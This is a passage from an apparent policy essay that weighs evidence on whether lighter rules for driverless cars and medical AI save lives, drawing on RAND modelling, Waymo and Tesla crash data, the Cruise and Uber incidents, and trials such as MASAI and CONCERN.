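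Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that a car is safe enough before it goes on sale. Companies also need other evidence, such as simulations and tests on closed tracks. Companies can use this result to show that the proof cautious regulators might want before deployment is impossible to get, while regulators can use it to show that companies cannot honestly claim, before deployment, to know how many lives their cars will save.

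### The case for deploying early

RAND's next study, *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The number of lives saved in any year is roughly the number of people human drivers would have killed, times the share of driving that automated cars have taken over, times how much safer they are. Kalra and Groves varied how soon the cars would arrive, how fast people would adopt them and how quickly they would improve, producing 500 scenarios, according to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*. Early deployment saved more lives in almost all of them, and over 30 years the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

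A simplified version shows where such a large number comes from. Suppose human drivers would kill 35,000 people a year. Driverless cars take over another 2% of all driving each year after launch. They start 10% safer than humans and gain five percentage points a year, so they reach 90% in year 17. One policy launches them now and the other waits until year 17. The table gives the lives saved over 30 years under this assumption and two less favourable ones.

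| Assumption | Launch at 10% safer | Wait for 90% safer |
|---|---|---|
| Cars improve at the same pace under both policies | 264,000 | 66,000 |
| Cars launched early never get beyond 10% safer | 33,000 | 66,000 |
| A backlash removes the early cars after year 5, and sales restart in year 17 at half the pace | 36,000 | 66,000 |

In the first row, an early launch saves only 57,000 lives before year 17. Most of the advantage comes later, because many of the cars are already on the road by the time they are very safe. For the same reason, launching early would still save far more people than waiting even if the first cars were 20% more dangerous than human drivers but improved at the same pace. They would cause about 700 extra deaths in their first four years, when there are few of them.

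As the second and third rows show, the case for deploying early fails if the cars stop improving after launch or if an early failure puts people off them for a generation. RAND's case is stronger than the one in the first row, because Kalra and Groves expected cars to improve faster once they were in use.

News coverage was less careful about timing. IBTimes UK's *Afraid of self-driving cars crashing?* claimed that cars only 10% safer could save 3,000 lives a year "right now". Ten percent of 35,200 deaths is 3,520, so the cars would have to do about 85% of the country's driving to save 3,000 lives.

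The two RAND studies are also in tension. *The Enemy of Good* recommends launching cars once they are 10% safer than human drivers, but nobody can drive the 51 billion miles needed to confirm that a car has reached that level. In practice, a regulator who follows this advice has to accept cars that may be somewhat better or somewhat worse than human drivers. The model's results suggest that this is a risk worth taking if the cars are monitored closely after launch.

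### What Waymo's record shows

Ten years after Musk's remark, one company, Waymo, has driven far enough to replace much of this modelling with data. By June 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

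| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
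| Injury to a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The smallest improvement is in rear-end crashes, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The pedestrian figures are especially relevant to the objection that driverless cars impose risks on people who never agreed to them, because those people appear to be among the main beneficiaries.

The expected numbers depend on how Waymo built the human baseline. It divided police-recorded crashes of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates by the miles people drive there, leaving out freeways. It then weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because crashes are more frequent in dense areas. It also raised the human injury figures to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about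 74%.

Waymo's reported reduction in injuries depends heavily on how often human drivers crash in the same city. Its injury rate per mile is only slightly lower in San Francisco than in Los Angeles, but the human rate is almost three times as high in San Francisco, so the reported reduction is 90% there and 65% in Los Angeles. Anyone who quotes the headline percentage for a new city is assuming that its human drivers crash as often as those in the five current cities.

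Some common doubts about Waymo's safety figures are weak. Its cars sometimes drive with nobody inside to injure, but crashes that set off airbags are also down 82%, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car. Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, still found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for recent human-driven models. Compared with all cars, the reduction was 92%.

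Other limits are harder to get round:

- For the most serious crashes, Waymo relies on police reports, and it lists a case as "unknown" when it has not yet obtained one. The count of three could rise.
- The comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. If one of its cars stops abruptly and two others collide while avoiding it, the crash does not count. (Police data on human drivers have the same gap.)
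- Most passengers would otherwise have taken a taxi, a bus or their own car, and the data can't tell us which. A Waymo ride that replaces a drunk driver prevents much more harm than one that replaces a sober taxi driver, and one that replaces a train journey may add risk.

Peer-reviewed studies agree with Waymo's own figures but aren't very independent of them, because Waymo's staff wrote the main papers. The largest study, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles, and Waymo reports that injury crashes with pedestrians were 92% lower and those at junctions 96% lower. The company publishes the underlying data so others can repeat the analysis, a practice praised by the research chief of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that some safety advocates still consider the data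 incomplete. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and a persistent critic of the industry, argues that beating the average isn't enough if a car drives negligently in particular situations or shifts risk onto particular groups of people.

### Whether deaths can be compared yet

Waymo's total is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but they assumed no deaths. By the autumn of 2025, at least two crashes involving Waymo cars had killed someone. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and another driver then struck the rider. Neither crash appears to have been the Waymo's fault, but the figure for human drivers also includes deaths regardless of fault.

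By the same reasoning, with two deaths so far, Waymo would have to drive about 580 million miles in total before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate is below the old national average. Waymo reported in 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week, so it could reach that total in about a year and a half if nobody else dies. The national rate is a rough standard because it includes freeways and country roads. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately.

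For now, serious injuries are a surrogate measure for deaths. They are a much better surrogate than the heartbeats in the CAST trial, because the same kinds of impact cause injuries and deaths, and because driving by Waymo's software doesn't involve alcohol, speeding or phone use, which are among the main causes of road deaths. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This was a company's simulation of its own product, but its results are consistent with the injury data.

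Driverless cars have saved very few lives so far, since human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance at the national rate. The argument rests on what they could do at scale. If they cut deaths by 80% and eventually did all the driving, they would save about 28,000 Americans a year, based on the 35,200 deaths Rosekind cited. Delaying adoption at every stage by one year would lead to roughly that many additional deaths in the long run. This is a very strong version of the argument, and it no longer depends on guesswork about whether the technology can work, but it does depend on the second premise. Where a state bans driverless taxis, the ban clearly causes delay. Elsewhere, the price of the vehicles and the work of preparing for each new city may matter more than any rule.

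### Tesla's figures

Tesla also publishes safety statistics that look just as good at first sight. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with one per about 700,000 miles for the average American driver.

Tesla's comparison is much weaker than Waymo's because a human was supervising the car. When Autopilot makes a mistake and the driver takes over in time to prevent a crash, the software's record looks better than it would have without the driver. Drivers also use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. And Tesla counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or another restraint, while the national average includes many milder crashes that police recorded.

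An airbag in a Waymo goes off about once every 20 million miles, on city streets with nobody at the wheel. The comparison with Tesla's figure is rough, because Tesla also counts other restraints, but that figure is not evidence that Tesla's software would be as safe if the driver stopped watching.

Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee on board to intervene. It asked NHTSA to keep its descriptions of those cars' crashes confidential, which made the crashes hard for outsiders to judge. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into nearly 2.9 million Teslas after reports that Tesla's more advanced driving software had run red lights and driven into oncoming lanes. Tesla may well reach Waymo's level of safety, but its published numbers are not enough to establish that it has.

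### Whether accidents delay the benefit

Another argument for caution applies even if delay leads to as many deaths as supporters of faster deployment claim. If a reckless company kills somebody, the public may turn against the whole technology, and the backlash may lead to more deaths than a slower launch would have. Two crashes help test this argument.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her, and Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The NTSB mainly blamed the driver's inattention, but also criticised Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's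 weak oversight.

Public opinion reacted to the crash. In surveys by the motoring organisation AAA, the share of American drivers who would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% a few months later, although it had been 78% at the start of 2017. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber sold its self-driving business in 2020. The House had already passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act, but the Senate's version had failed by the end of 2018, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* recounts. The crash was not the only cause, because several senators had objected to the bill days earlier. Waymo launched its paid taxi service in the Phoenix area in December 2018, nine months after Herzberg's death.

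In July 2023 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran full-page newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". That October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's staff played the video to officials but did not point out the dragging, and some officials never saw that part because of a poor internet connection. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits three weeks after the crash, accusing it of withholding the footage.

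The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise later paid a criminal fine for a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

A safety lapse can certainly delay the benefit from the company responsible, and concealing the lapse probably did Cruise more damage than the crash. The evidence that a lapse delays other companies is weaker. Waymo had driven about 7.1 million driverless miles at the time of the Cruise crash, and its total has since grown almost fortyfold. Waymo might have grown even faster without Cruise's lapse, but regulators and passengers were evidently able to tell the two companies apart, and this was partly because both had to report their crashes. Those reporting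 rules therefore helped limit the backlash, and a company that cares about the harm from delay has a reason to support them.

### Failures that crash rates miss

In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The Austin school district then counted at least 19 times that autumn when a Waymo illegally passed one of its buses, including several after Waymo had updated the software to prevent this. Waymo issued a recall in December, which meant another software update, and the NTSB opened its own investigation in January 2026. The same month, a Waymo hit a child who had run out from behind a parked car near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child suffered minor injuries. Waymo reported that its car had braked from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before the impact, and argued that an attentive human driver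 would have hit the child at a higher speed.

Nobody was hurt in the school bus incidents, so they don't appear in any table of injuries. They still matter because they risk a severe harm so rare that it may not occur even once in 271 million miles. School transport officials estimate that American drivers illegally pass stopped school buses around 40 million times a year, or about 12 times per million miles driven. By that standard, Waymo's cars may be no worse than human drivers. But a person who gets a ticket may learn from it, while a fault in Waymo's software is present in every car in the fleet until the company fixes it, and its first fix did not work.

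Robotaxis can also harm people without crashing. Maxwell (2026), in *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies*, describes Waymos that delayed emergency crews, made large traffic jams worse and drove through construction zones. If a patient dies because a robotaxi blocked an ambulance, the death will not count as a road death. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that supporters of the resulting bill want national standards to keep autonomous vehicles out of the way of emergency crews. In Texas, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026), one Waymo tried to enter a carpool lane in the wrong direction in March 2026 and another drove into floodwater in April. The company then recalled about 3,500 cars.

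None of this comes close to outweighing hundreds of avoided injuries, but it explains why even an administration that wants fewer rules has started writing new ones. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is drafting safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road.

### One company's record and rules for everyone

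Waymo's results are good enough that banning its service from a city now needs a strong justification. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, is right to call these cars safer and to ask who benefits from keeping them off the road. But supporters of lighter rules tend to infer from the safety of Waymo's cars that autonomous vehicles in general are safer. That inference is wrong because Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo and under the same state rules, does not have a comparable safety record.

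The robotaxi safety record applies even less well to other vehicles. Driverless trucks are heavy and spend most of their time on freeways, which Waymo's comparison excludes. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and lawsuits as companies move from testing trucks to using them. Robotaxi data can't show whether that wariness is justified.

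It also matters which rules are relaxed. Requiring a brake pedal in a car with no driver protects nobody, so dropping the requirement does little harm and may speed up deployment. Overriding state laws is riskier, because the existing federal standards barely cover how a computer drives. Blumenthal and Fraade-Blanar (2020) point out that a car could meet every one of them and still "drive headfirst into the nearest wall". If Congress overrides the states before the new federal standards are ready, a company with a much worse system than Waymo's could operate with little to stop it until people got hurt.

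Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, opposes the bill's broad federal authority for related reasons. He also appeals to saving lives, but in support of regulation. He told the House subcommittee that more than 100 people die on American roads each day and that carmakers have a history of charging extra for life-saving technology until regulators require it (Brooks, 2026). On that view, the harmful delay is in making existing safety equipment compulsory.

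The truck framework's approach fits the evidence better than a general exemption would, because each manufacturer has to show that its own vehicle drives at least as safely as a human. A similar rule for taxis would add little delay for Waymo, which already prepares safety cases before releasing new software and publishes the crash data a regulator would want.

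## Medical AI: lighter rules for software that diagnoses and treats

Medical software now reads scans, warns nurses that a patient is getting worse, suggests diagnoses to doctors and, in Utah, writes some prescriptions. Patients can die if the software makes a mistake in any of these jobs, or if they go without software that works. Researchers have tested several of these systems in randomised trials, so medical AI has better evidence than most other uses of AI, but only a few of the trials counted deaths.

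### The argument from delayed treatment

Brian Williamson warns in a CEPA essay that delaying AI "will cost lives". His medical figures come from a study of breast cancer surgery, in which an eight-week delay raised the risk of death by 17% and a twelve-week delay by 26%. These are relative increases, so a woman whose risk would have been 10% faces 11.7% after an eight-week delay. Among 10,000 such women, that is 170 extra deaths.

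The study was about waiting for an operation, though, and the argument extends to AI only if "AI can lower costs and improve access". Software that reads mammograms faster leads to an earlier diagnosis. If patients then have to wait for a surgeon, finding more cancers sooner may lengthen the wait. To connect the 17% to the EU's AI Act, Williamson would have to show that software shortens the wait for surgery and that the Act holds the software back.

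Other writers make the appeal more broadly. *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (Stinson, 2026), a September column for the conservative site Townhall, warns that slowing medical AI risks harm to patients. Free the People's *Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA* extends to health software the old complaint that Americans die waiting for drug approvals. The Fulcrum's *AI Could Save Thousands* suggests that generative AI could save hundreds of thousands of lives if policymakers stopped waiting for "risk-free perfection". American regulators have not required perfection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a program that screens people with diabetes for eye disease with no specialist checking its work. The program met the FDA's targets in its main trial even though it missed about one case in eight.

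In *The Hidden Healthcare Cost of AI Overreach* (2025), Pandolfi argued for a federal pause on state AI laws. A medical device maker might need an independent audit for New York, consumer disclosures for Utah and yearly impact assessments for Colorado, and Pandolfi warned that these costs lead to "missed opportunities to save lives". The worry about duplicated paperwork is reasonable, but most of the burden was still hypothetical. Colorado was the only state to have passed such a law, and Pandolfi acknowledged that Colorado's law broadly exempted products under federal regulation.

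### The 400,000 figure

None of these writers estimates how many deaths a particular rule causes. The best-known estimate in the European debate is that AI could save 380,000 to 403,000 lives a year in the EU. It comes from *The socio-economic impact of AI in healthcare* (Biundo, Pease and colleagues, 2020), which the consultancy Deloitte prepared for MedTech Europe, the medical device industry's trade association. About 4.7 million people died in the EU in 2019, so the estimate implies that AI could prevent roughly one death in twelve.

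The consultants multiplied the number of people who die of a condition each year by the percentage by which an AI application might reduce those deaths, then added up the results. The table compares their upper estimates with the number of lives saved that the text attributes to specific applications.

| Type of AI | Lives saved a year (upper estimate) | Lives the text attributes to specific uses |
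|---|---|---|
| Wearable devices | 313,000 | 1,800 (predicting falls) |
| Patient monitoring | 42,000 | 42,000 (taking medicines as prescribed, predicting emergencies) |
| Medical imaging | 41,000 | 29,500 (breast screening, better scans with less radiation, chest X-rays) |
| Personalised apps | 7,000 | 7,000 (weight loss) |

Wearables account for more than three-quarters of the total, but fewer than 1% of the lives they supposedly save are explained in the text. Most of the rest probably come from predicting heart failure, for which the text includes an estimate of money saved but none of lives saved. Its sources on heart failure include a paper about epileptic seizures and a manufacturer's web page about an algorithm for implanted heart devices, which are not wearables.

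One of the smaller items that are easier to check is the 20,000 lives saved by better use of medicines. This estimate assumes that patients will take selfies while swallowing their pills, so that an app can alert someone when they don't. Biundo and colleagues attribute about 200,000 deaths a year to patients not taking their medicines properly. Their evidence for the app includes a news story about a small study in which it improved compliance by half. The study measured pill-taking, which is a surrogate for deaths.

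For breast cancer, the estimate is that AI could save up to 16,000 lives a year out of 85,000 deaths, or 19%. An independent British panel concluded in 2012 that inviting women to mammography reduces their deaths from breast cancer by about 20%. To reach the estimated figure, AI would have to reduce deaths by nearly as much again as the whole screening programme does.

Adding the items together also counts some people twice, such as a heart patient whose survival is credited to both a watch and a hospital monitor. Biundo and colleagues acknowledge that their results show the "size of the potential rather than net benefits". Some of the organizations that used the number had an interest in it. MedTech Europe (2020) announced that "400,000 lives can potentially be saved annually through AI" and invited representatives of the European Commission and Parliament to the launch. Intel, which helped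 fund the work along with three medical device companies, repeated the figure on its policy blog.

Even if the number were right, it would not be a count of deaths caused by regulation. The applications were already on sale in parts of Europe in 2020. The report lists several obstacles to wider use, including incompatible data, old hospital computers, missing payment schemes and untrained staff as well as unclear law. It describes existing legal frameworks as adequate but in need of more guidance, and recommends "transparent standards in approval procedures" for medical algorithms. The report makes a better case for spending on hospital computing than for weakening safety measures.

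### What governments changed and the reasons they gave

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness devices, such as fitness trackers, and on decision-support software, which helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. According to The Compliance Signal's *FDA Overhauls Digital Health Oversight* (2026), the agency will use "enforcement discretion" for some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, meaning it will choose not to apply its device rules. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) adds that this discretion also covers certain prediction software, and that the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. National Law Review reports that devices that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen can also avoid oversight if they meet certain conditions. According to MeriTalk,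 products that their makers advertise as "medical or clinical grade" cannot avoid it.

The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, gave mainly economic reasons for the changes. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, quote his aim to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" and note that the agency skipped the usual public comment. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that he also promoted the changes as good for investment. Fierce Healthcare's *FDA paves way for more consumer wearables to hit the market* comes closest to a health reason, linking the changes to the government's plans for treating chronic disease.

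Lawyers disagree about how much changed. The Compliance Signal, a newsletter, called the changes the largest deregulation of digital health in a decade, while the law firm Covington (2026) found no fundamental shift because most of the old policy remained. Both can be right, since a few revised sentences may cover many products. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) argues that many generative AI tools that suggest diagnoses would probably have needed FDA approval before and could now reach clinics without it.

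The argument about saving lives is less relevant to these changes than either side suggests. According to Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), the agency kept its oversight of software that replaces a clinician's judgment or influences urgent care. Those uses are the most likely to save lives or cause deaths, so most of the products it released from review probably have little effect on the number of deaths. The main exceptions are the diagnostic tools that STAT raised concerns about.

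In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping a requirement from the previous administration that makers of certified health-record software show users how the AI tools they supply were trained and tested. The proposed rule's title includes the phrase "Deregulatory Actions to Unleash Prosperity". *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, a Washington Examiner opinion article written on behalf of the administration, likewise sets a goal of "America's global AI dominance", for the sake of human flourishing, competitiveness and national security.

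An earlier Fox News opinion article opposed such disclosure, arguing that surgeons will not stop operating to read a research summary. That is true, but a hospital's purchasing committee can read one before it buys. Requiring disclosure also causes little delay, since developers already have the information.

The EU's postponement of duties on high-risk AI began with a European Commission proposal in November 2025. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the Commission proposed moving the deadline from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. It cited simpler rules, European competitiveness, and the fact that the technical standards companies would need to follow were not ready. The last reason is hard to object to, because a company that cannot find out what a rule requires may hold back a good product without making it any safer.

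The columnists argued that lighter rules would save lives. The officials mostly cited cost, investment and competition, and none of the three governments based its case on an estimate of deaths from delay. The way health care is paid for can also cause delay. *AI's rocky road in health care* (Owens, 2026) describes a Peterson Health Technology Institute report which found that AI in American health care has spread fastest in billing and claims management, because the payment system rewards it there. The institute wants reform of both regulation and payment. Until insurers pay for a tool that prevents deaths, removing a regulatory review may get it to market sooner without getting it to many patients.

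### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

The best test of AI in screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the usual method, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, according to Lund University, software scored each scan for risk, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

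Sánchez reports that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). They also did 44% fewer readings. In an earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

Finding more cancer does not necessarily save lives, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused illness. Treating them does only harm, a problem known as overdiagnosis. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in January, reported this final part of the trial. It found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

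Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was not appreciably worse than two radiologists, and it succeeded. It didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers, though the details are encouraging. For example, the AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers and the other group had 89. Hall's *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (2026) leads with this 16% difference.

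AI led to the detection of 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers therefore would not have appeared in that time. Doctors might have found them at the next screening, when some would have been harder to treat, or they might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. This is reasonable evidence of earlier detection, but a cancer that would never have caused harm can also be small and confined to the breast.

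The trial's sensitivity figures, 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, don't show whether AI prevents deaths or increases overdiagnosis, and neither was an outcome of the trial. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers, so finding an overdiagnosed cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. A trial large enough to measure deaths from breast cancer would probably take more than a decade, by which time developers would have replaced the software many times.

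MASAI is still a strong argument for using AI in screening programmes, because saving radiologists' time is valuable even if detection stays the same. At least one radiologist read every scan in the trial, and the workload still fell by almost half. That result does not support the common complaint that human review makes AI useless. RealClearHealth's *The War on Medical AI Is Raising Your Healthcare Bill* (2026) makes a version of this complaint, arguing that requiring a person to check every result keeps specialists as a bottleneck.

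### Hospital warnings and the trials that counted deaths

Hospitals also use software to predict which patients are about to deteriorate. The best-known failure is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was made by Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model before Andrew Wong and colleagues published an outside test in 2021, using more than 38,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

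Sánchez notes that the model's area under the curve was 0.63. This measures the chance that the model ranks a patient who will develop sepsis above one who won't. A coin toss would score 0.5, and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Wong and colleagues found that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital stays. They did not show that anyone died because of it. The likelier harm was that nurses and doctors spent time on false alarms, or felt reassured when no alarm came. Epic later overhauled the model, but only after customers had used it for years, and few of them could have known how weak it was.

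Another sepsis program, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System, did much better. According to Scientific American, about 2,000 staff at five Johns Hopkins sites used it over two years. The results suggested earlier diagnosis and fewer deaths, although the researchers did not assign patients at random. As with Waymo and Cruise, two products for the same job differed greatly, and a buyer could not have known which was better from their purpose or their makers' claims.

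Topol, a cardiologist who follows medical AI, reported in 2024 that none of the field's 88 published randomised trials had aimed mainly to reduce deaths. A few studies have since measured deaths.

| System | How researchers compared patients | Deaths with AI | Deaths without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning based on nurses' records | Random assignment of hospital units | 0.55% in hospital | 0.95% in hospital |
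| Heart-trace alert for high risk of death | Random assignment | 3.6% within 90 days | 4.3% within 90 days |
| Heart-trace alert for weak pumping | Random assignment | 4.3% within 30 days | 4.5% within 30 days |
| Warning system in New Jersey | Before and after | 18.6% of high-risk patients | 23.1% of high-risk patients |

The first row is the CONCERN trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* that nurses often sense a patient is getting worse before the vital signs show it, and respond by checking more often and writing more notes. The software looks for those patterns in the records and shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red mark, updated hourly.

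No medical software has a stronger life-saving argument than this system. The researchers assigned 37 hospital units to use it and 37 to carry on as usual, and analysed 60,893 stays. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the risk of death was 36% lower with the warnings (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%). NEJM Journal Watch calculates that one fewer patient died for every 250 treated in a unit with the system. At that rate, delaying its use by a year would lead to about 4,000 more deaths for every million such stays.

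The true effect may be smaller because of how the trial counted deaths. Rossetti and colleagues followed each patient only until the first serious event. If a patient died after an unexpected transfer to intensive care, they recorded only the transfer. Unexpected transfers were 25% more common with the warnings, so some deaths may have gone uncounted. But the extra transfers may equally be how the system saves lives, by getting patients to intensive care in time. Comparing all deaths in hospital, including those after a transfer, would help separate these explanations.

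The two heart-trace trials show that the benefit depends on what the software is used for. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) reports a trial of 15,965 patients in which software warned doctors about those most likely to die. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, most of the benefit was among the patients the software flagged, whose risk of death fell by 31%. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a trial in which software looked for weak hearts instead. The alerts made no detectable difference to deaths or to how many patients had a heart scan.

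The New Jersey figures come from Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients at Risk Earlier*, which describes a 2026 study of 23,132 patients. An 18% fall in the adjusted odds of death is impressive, but other changes in the hospitals' care over the same period could have contributed. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a randomised trial in four South Korean hospitals that should provide better evidence on this kind of system. The trial finished recruiting in March 2026, and the researchers expect to submit the first results in 2027.

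*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 randomised trials across heart medicine. AI improved the main outcome in 22 of them, but that outcome was usually a step in care, such as the time needed to take a scan. The largest trial introduced AI stethoscopes to British practices serving 1.55 million people and did not increase diagnoses of heart failure. The reviewers pooled trials of software that interprets heart images and found 26% fewer major events, such as heart attacks, but they rated the certainty of the pooled evidence as low or very low.

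Some medical AI very probably saves lives, and trials can identify which. These trials can be quick: CONCERN ran for one year at each hospital group. This weakens the claim that requiring evidence about deaths would delay a good product by a decade, which is true for breast screening but not for software that predicts which patients will die within the week.

### When the alternative is no care

Defenders of lighter rules can fairly answer much of this evidence by pointing out that most studies compare AI with a doctor, but many patients can't see one. RealClearHealth makes this point about rural areas without specialists, and even STAT, which calls for more safety research, describes patients' access to care as "abysmal". AI also offers a faster route to care than training more doctors, which takes years, as Penn LDI (a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania) notes.

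Suppose doctors detect 90% of cases of a disease and a program detects 80%. If everyone can see a doctor, replacing doctors with the program means missing 10 more cases in every 100. If only half of patients can see a doctor, doctors detect 45 cases in every 100, while the program, if available to everyone, would detect 80. In that situation, a rule that kept the program off the market until it matched doctors would leave 35 more cases in every 100 undetected.

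With the same numbers, a narrow exemption can do better than a broad one. If patients who have a doctor continue to see one and only the others use the program, the total rises to 85. The argument is therefore stronger for relaxing human review where no human is available to do it than for relaxing it everywhere.

Wearables fit this argument poorly, since people who buy expensive watches usually aren't the ones with the least medical care. Chatbots fit it better, because millions of people already ask general-purpose ones about their symptoms. Free the People argues that strict rules would make companies remove medical features instead of improving them. Patients would then get worse answers from the same chatbot or switch to one that nobody has tested.

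Human review may also protect patients less than its supporters assume. In a randomised trial described by Sánchez, doctors working through written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently failed to use much of what the model got right. Current models are far stronger, so requiring a doctor's approval could now lower accuracy in some tasks. But written cases contain the relevant facts, whereas a real patient may forget to mention one. The review also cites experiments in which doctors followed wrong AI advice, and a tired doctor who approves everything delays care without making it much safer.

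Doctors who rely on AI may lose skill. In one study, specialists performing colonoscopies without AI found growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced, but in only 22.4% after they had got used to working with it. A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the drop, but if it did, human review will become less useful as doctors rely more on the software.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

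In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common chronic-condition medicines without a doctor. For somebody who would otherwise run out of blood pressure tablets, a quick renewal might well prevent a stroke. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (Stinson, 2026) praises the FDA for not intervening, which the agency could justify because it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

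A second pilot, which began in October with the company Nolla Health, lets an AI issue new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a report by the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review, describes the pilot's rules. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

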